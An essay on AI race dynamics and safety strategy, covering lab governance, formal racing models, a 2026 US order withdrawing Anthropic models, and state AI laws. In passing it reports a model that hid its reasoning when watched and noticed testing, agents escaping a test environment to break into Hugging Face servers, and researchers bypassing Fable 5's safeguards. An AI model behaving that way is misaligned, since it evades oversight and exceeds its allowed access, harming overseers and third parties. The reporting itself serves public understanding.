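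The importance of hardware also makes AI easier to halt. Yudkowsky put halting in the unanimous class partly because the raw materials were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. Frontier training now depends on a few chip makers, so the states that control their factories could, for now, hold back the rest. That makes a halt majoritarian, which by his standards is still very difficult but no longer hopeless. It would become unanimous again if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

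The premise that AI will be safe at the first attempt looks like the weakest in 2026. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that no amount of testing could establish this, because ten thousand trials in simulation are not a fair sample of what happens once in the real world. Developers now face a version of this problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

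David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn. He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error but now needed "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A small group that avoided politics would also need to be nearly perfect the first time, because it would have no regulator to catch its mistakes.

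Even a safe AI would not be enough if rivals could still build dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up eventually. If each new project carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. He similarly objected that AIs that deliberately limit their own abilities make no difference to the outcome unless they can stop the unlimited ones. A safe commercial model also does not prevent a competitor from training an unsafe one. To satisfy this premise, a group would have to build an AI that could stop every other project on Earth, and be willing to let it do so.

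Yudkowsky argued for planning as if the first-mover effect were real, without claiming to be certain of it, because an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly if progress is slow. If no jump came, people could switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. But he also thought majoritarian strategies took decades, so a group that waited to see how fast AI developed might not have time to switch.

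Most people who favour small groups today hope for less than this. They want to affect which company leads and how careful it is.

### Founding a developer

In May 2015, Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI started as a nonprofit later that year. Its founders said they would work for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to make a financial return. They accepted that there would be a race to develop AI and wanted to influence who won.

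The result was a bigger race. OpenAI opened a for-profit subsidiary, took billions of dollars from Microsoft and released ChatGPT, which set off a "massive investment gold rush", according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Several of OpenAI's leaders later started competitors. Musk founded xAI, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's safety lead Lilian Weng then joined, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

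Anthropic also came out of OpenAI. Amodei and his co-founders left because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in December 2026, citing Business Insider. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that Amodei had been talking about the danger of superintelligence since 2013, before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented the danger to promote a product.

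Anthropic's idea of its purpose has shifted, though. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there and resigned in the summer of 2026, recalls in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more able) at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. He traces this shift to the company's founding premise, because people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how hard it was to get a decision that risked Anthropic's position.

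Amodei defends Anthropic's pace with his idea of a "race to the top", in which safety advances at the leading developers spread to the others. This has happened to some extent. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safety measures to what its models could do, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. But Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. So a careless competitor can also lead others to lower their standards under these policies. Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic has treated OpenAI with too much suspicion to influence it by example.

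Each founding added a competitor, and in the best-known formal model of an AI race, extra competitors usually make everyone less careful. It is harder to say what would have happened without the two foundings. Many of the same researchers might have worked for Google, and some other company might have started the boom a little later.

Which developer leads also matters, not only how many there are. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the best argument for having a careful company in the lead. He supports working for a global pause, but also wants a plan in case nobody can get one. Under his plan, a company with a six-month lead could stop just short of superintelligence and spend that time on alignment research, with the help of very advanced AIs. If two careful companies were two months ahead of everyone else, they could agree to pause for two months. Alexander calls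 this plan dangerous, but sees no better one if the race cannot be stopped.

On this argument, founding a careful developer helps only if the company is in front at the critical time and is then willing to give up its lead. There are some signs of such willingness. Amodei called in 2026 for a slower pace at the frontier, and Altman endorsed his plan. In early December Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next generation of models. These steps are far smaller than giving up an entire lead, and Zarkesh's account gives reason to doubt that Anthropic would do that. The company also does not appear to believe in abstaining from politics, given how much money it spends on it.

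### Who controls the company

Founders can try to keep a company's aims from changing by writing them into its legal structure. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft had no direct say in governance despite its investment. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, who sat on the board, reportedly played a key role.

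Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever changed sides and signed their letter. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out soon left the board. He regained his board seat the following March.

Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for part of that week, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The episode is therefore much better evidence about the limits of a board's power than about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous project. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run a company whose staff were about to leave. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was planning a sale of their shares.

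Anthropic's founders have guarded against outside shareholders more thoroughly. Fortune described the arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), after the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if the holding company includes fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules that create it can be amended.

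These arrangements should stop investors from forcing the company to put profit first. They offer less protection against the forces that defeated OpenAI's board. The trust could elect directors who wanted to replace Amodei, but those directors would face founders who hold a majority of the other votes and a workforce that might side with them. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that the flotation has made many employees millionaires and some billionaires. They too therefore have a lot to lose from a long pause.

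Anthropic reportedly cannot cancel about 80% of its $518 billion in computing commitments, or some $414 billion. If its directors voted to stop training, the company would still owe that money, and would have to earn it from existing models or raise it from investors. Even a trust that could halt Anthropic would have no authority over OpenAI, Google or any developer in China.

### Working inside

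Employees brought Altman back, so in principle they could also push a company towards caution. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff who object loudly, or resign and speak out, have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort. One reason is that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and another is that companies worry about losing people they need if staff decide their employer is the villain.

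OpenAI's safety teams have still been unstable. In May 2024, the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That summer a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

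Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and according to the three researchers' open letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

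OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press report in Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they had found a significant breach beyond anything in the letter, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

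OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a rule as a pretext. Either way, an employee who wants outsiders to check a company's safety work can share only what the company permits, and the company can withdraw that permission overnight. Wang feared that colleagues would now expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

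She and 1,385 other people had also signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes her rough guess that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of the staff of frontier companies. These insiders evidently did not think they could slow the race from inside their companies, so they turned to politics.

On the day the researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He thought these reasons were weaker than they looked, because the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes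 conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejected each company's claim that it had to win the race because only it would behave morally.

Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will come in time. He invited researchers to join nonprofits such as his own LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design, so his alternative is another small group rather than a mass movement. But LawZero's money comes partly from politics, since Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work.

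People who stay or join do not necessarily think the companies are safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a grant-maker for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that this kind of technology would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought he could do useful work there while the company existed.

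Alexander's plan for a failed pause supports that choice. If the race continues, he wants the leading companies to have the best possible alignment teams in the final months, and every safety researcher who resigns makes those teams worse. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks resignations with public warnings obviously work.

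The answer probably depends on the job. Alexander's reasoning is persuasive for an alignment researcher who would be hard to replace at a leading company. It is much less persuasive for someone whose work mainly makes the models more capable, unless that person trusts the company to use its lead well. Not everyone who stays has a plan. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which colleagues accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

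Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team a little before Coxon and joined METR. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, good people inside one company cannot fix the problem, since the pressure comes from the other companies. An outside evaluator can at least examine several companies and tell the public what it finds, but METR cannot order any of them to stop.

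### MIRI's change of course

MIRI pursued a local strategy for about two decades, longer than almost anyone else, so its reasons for giving it up are worth knowing. In 2010 it still considered a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, because AI offered such large benefits and competitive advantages. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) named Friendly AI as the institute's main approach, but also listed international cooperation among the topics that deserved research, as a way to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

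In 2013 MIRI narrowed its work to technical research. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, told Open Philanthropy that nobody else would make the technical progress, and that technical work attracted stronger talent and more academic interest than strategy work did. Other groups had also taken over much of the movement-building. From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a new research programme and kept the results largely private. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who was by then running MIRI, reported that the programme had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

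MIRI had no comparable technical plan when it turned to policy and communications in 2023. It had lost hope of a technical solution in time and had found the public more willing to listen than expected. In a January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI expected a catastrophe unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI development. Research was still a priority, but ranked third.

In a May 2024 communications plan, MIRI said it would not invest in protests or grassroots campaigning, which were not among its strengths and which others were already doing. It kept to this plan in 2025, addressing the public and governments through its book and draft treaty and leaving protests to groups like PauseAI.

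MIRI gave up on making AI safe at the first attempt, at least in the time available, but Yudkowsky and Soares still expect the first superintelligence to settle the outcome for everyone. In 2003 that belief was a reason to ignore governments and try to build the AI first. Now that they think nobody can build it safely, the same belief is their reason for asking governments to stop everyone, including the most careful developers.

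## Whether a careful developer can stop others building unsafely

People who still put their hopes in one careful developer have to say what its rivals will do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment of this problem. It models an AI race and assumes a first-mover effect, so only the winner's AI matters.

### The racing model

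In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, even a weak team can overtake most rivals by skimping on safety.

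Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This does not depend on n, because a larger field has more rivals to overtake but puts the team near the front less often.
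- Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut gains it εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. The cut therefore costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if μ is at least en. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2. Three extra competitors therefore raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%, although every team fears a disaster as much as before.

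More information usually makes things worse. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful, with s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to undercut it. The chances of disaster at e = 1 are:

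| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

However, full information can be safer than private information when μ and e are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger slightly when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

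AI companies publish test results for their models and can try out each other's products, so they are closer to full information about each other than to ignorance. In that case, a careful leader can take as many precautions as its lead allows, but no more. This supports Alexander's plan for a leading company to spend its last months on alignment, but it also implies that the plan fails if the lead is small.

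### What each remedy changes

Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, which reduce the number of teams, n, and building trust, which reduces the enmity between them, e. Only the product en matters in the formula, so halving the enmity among five teams does as much good as halving their number. The paper does not calculate the effects of a law or of a single team's commitment to safety, but its payoffs are enough to do so. The figures below assume five teams, μ = e = 1, no information about capabilities and, where there is a law, a minimum safety level of 0.9.

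| Change | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One team commits to total safety | 75% |
| Two teams merge | 75% |
| Enmity halves | 60% |
| The legal minimum binds all five teams | 10% |
| The minimum misses one team, which fears disaster as much as the others do | 29% |
| The minimum misses one team, which takes no precautions | 98% |

In a race between five teams, a team that commits to total safety wins only about one race in 5,000. There is no disaster when it wins, but when it loses, the risk is the same as if only the other four had raced. Its commitment therefore has about the same effect on the risk as merging two of the teams.

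The case for a careful developer is much stronger when it has only one rival. A rival that knows about the commitment can raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it needs to cut fewer corners to stay ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, even though the careful team loses two races out of three. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, lists three American companies with a clear lead and several others developing frontier models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

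A legal minimum works better than the other remedies because it slows every team equally and leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged. The teams should welcome it, since each one's expected payoff rises from 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 with no law to 0.18 with a minimum of 0.9. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race. But a team that escaped the law while the others obeyed could expect 0.30, so each has a reason to seek an exemption.

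The last two rows of the table show that the effect of a law with a gap depends heavily on which team escapes it. A self-interested outsider competing against slow rivals would choose a safety level of about 0.55, so the law would still be far better than no law. An outsider that ignores the danger would win almost every time. With that outsider in the race and no law, the risk would be about 88%, and the law would raise it further by holding back the only teams that might have beaten the outsider.

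### Objections and later models

In the model, safety only slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their products to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is right about faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for precautions that annoy customers and for rare catastrophes, since a product may work well until it causes one. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse had real drawbacks.

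In the 2013 model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams earn money from products along the way and share the market according to their speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), precautions lower a team's payoff and slow it down, but the risk falls only on the unsafe team. This is very different from the 2013 model, in which one team's disaster ruins everyone.

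*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how much this private risk matters. Two teams that are always safe get 59 points each. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one gets 5.4 and the unsafe one 121.6, and two unsafe teams get 68 each. An unsafe team keeps its points only if it avoids a private disaster, which has probability p. Cutting corners therefore beats being safe against a safe rival if 121.6(1 − p) is more than 59. This gives three ranges:

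- Below p = 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both teams to be unsafe.
- From 0.515 to 0.921, both teams being safe and both being unsafe are each stable.
- Above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

Penalties for unsafe development would have the same effect as a higher p. In the middle range, a government might only need to convince each team that the other will develop safely. But as the title suggests, a team that is falling behind is the most likely to abandon safety, so that confidence may not last once one team pulls ahead.

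*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to maximum speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and "pacing" (slowing down so that safety can catch up) can be equilibria. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But in one version of the model, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Good alignment research may therefore make cooperation easier but still not be enough to bring it about.

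States may also have selfish reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two countries that choose between a moratorium and a race with a safety level of 0.85. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the advantage of winning. Suppose that 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster, and that a country whose rival has paused has an even chance of winning if it pauses too and is certain to win if it races. Pausing is then worth 1 − W/2 and racing is worth 0.85, so a selfish country whose rival has paused races only if W is above 0.3.

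A windfall clause, under which the winner shares very large profits, would have a similar effect by leaving the losers better off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to the 2013 model. Companies could sign one without legislation, but they would need a way to make the winner pay.

These later models weaken the claim that racing is inevitable. They provide less evidence that private groups can stop it, because the models with the most encouraging results have only two players, and a company still has to trust that its rival will not speed up.

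### How the US government withdrew two models

A company can set an example, publish its methods or merge with a rival, while a state can order a company to stop and prosecute it if it refuses. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order of this kind. A state can also impose the same rule on companies that do not trust each other, restrict the sale of chips and negotiate with other states.

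Relations between the two were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In April Anthropic had also announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and withheld it from wide release. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work.

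On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

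The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could help make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

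Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration attack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

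If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable did not take this ability away from foreign militaries. The government may still have had reason to fear other ways around the safeguards, since Anthropic says no model can resist them all.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter relied on a 2018 export-control law, using a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters cited. A customer who uses a model over the internet does not receive the model itself, and export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access. According to a post on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department probably could not have put the models on its control list instead, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would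 have created the entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the order. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of future models and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

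No board or safety team has managed to stop a leading company nearly this quickly, and the order needed no new law. But it restricted access only to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. The government said it feared foreign hackers, while most safety organisations worry about AI that nobody can control. The order also applied to only one company, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

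Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. A movement that wins this power for the state cannot choose who will use it, so the law's standards and right of appeal matter as much as the power itself.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing AI models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to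 select. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

After the action against Anthropic, developers had a strong reason to cooperate anyway. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release it widely. Sam Altman accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in practice, because the government now approves releases one by one and has shown what can happen to a company that resists. The Center warns that a president could secretly use this power to favour friendly companies or to demand political changes to a model's answers.

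Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. OpenAI later submitted its Astra model for review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither companies nor officials have to publish the results, or even say whether a review took place. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had agreed in September to settle a lawsuit over the documents. In November, however, it declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

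Some secrecy is reasonable, since published hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train for the tests. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government could keep the tests secret and still tell developers what level of computation or ability triggers a review. In the racing model, a secret minimum does little to reassure a company that its rivals are obeying it too.

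### Open models and foreign developers

The framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Ramkumar reported for The Wall Street Journal in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). It covers only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An order like the one in June would also be much less useful against an open model. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on servers the company controlled. No company can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a government that wants to control open models has to act before their release.

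The US government also has no direct authority over a Chinese developer working in China. Critics of the June measures, such as RANE in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), argue that the measures slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The last two rows of the remedies table describe this danger. How serious it is depends on how much Chinese developers fear disaster and how close behind they are.

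American officials try to keep Chinese companies behind by restricting chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip these companies can buy under licence is the H200, which is in Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These controls can slow a rival without its consent, which no private group could do. They may also increase hostility and encourage China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to make their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

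An agreement between the two governments would address the gap more directly, but they have not come close to agreeing on limits to development. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on 24 September, Trump wrote that he did not intend to negotiate limits on AI, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Officials did agree to set up a US-China AI Dialogue, and the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other.

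The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

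Neither side announced limits on training, inspections of data centres or a shared standard for releasing models. The dialogue may still build some trust, which is a benefit in the 2013 model. But Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Chinese officials reason the same way about American models, both countries will keep racing.

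## Lobbying and legislation

While the two governments talked, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Safety groups have also helped to stop Congress from overriding state laws. So lobbying has changed what developers must disclose, but these laws don't restrict who may build advanced AI, since none requires a licence or an official's approval to train a model. An earlier California bill went further than any of them, but the governor vetoed it.

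### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, with the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. An early version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in it, with a margin for error. This is very hard to judge before the model exists, and Wiener replaced the requirement with a duty to take reasonable care. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed further amendments, including outside audits and a board to oversee the new regulator. Wiener later dropped the plan for a new regulator but kept the board.

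OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely, including during training. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could have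 sued violators.

The bill would have attached conditions to training and prohibited some releases, which no state law does today. But developers would not have needed a licence or anyone's approval of a model in advance, and they would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large ones. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), called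 the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report, which favoured transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025, although it used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised a year before. The scope had hardly changed, but the duties no longer included a shutdown capability, outside audits or any ban on release. This suggests that the duties had mattered more to the veto than the threshold had.

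According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. A company must follow its published framework but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.14% of the $700 million that chips for a 10^26-operation training run would cost.

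Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks of this kind in 2023. The law required them to continue what they had been doing voluntarily, and made it harder to stop quietly. The law probably matters more for a company that would otherwise have published nothing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept one of the strongest parts of SB 1047, a ban on large developers releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

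Technology trade groups lobbied against the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Bores and Gounardes did get an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

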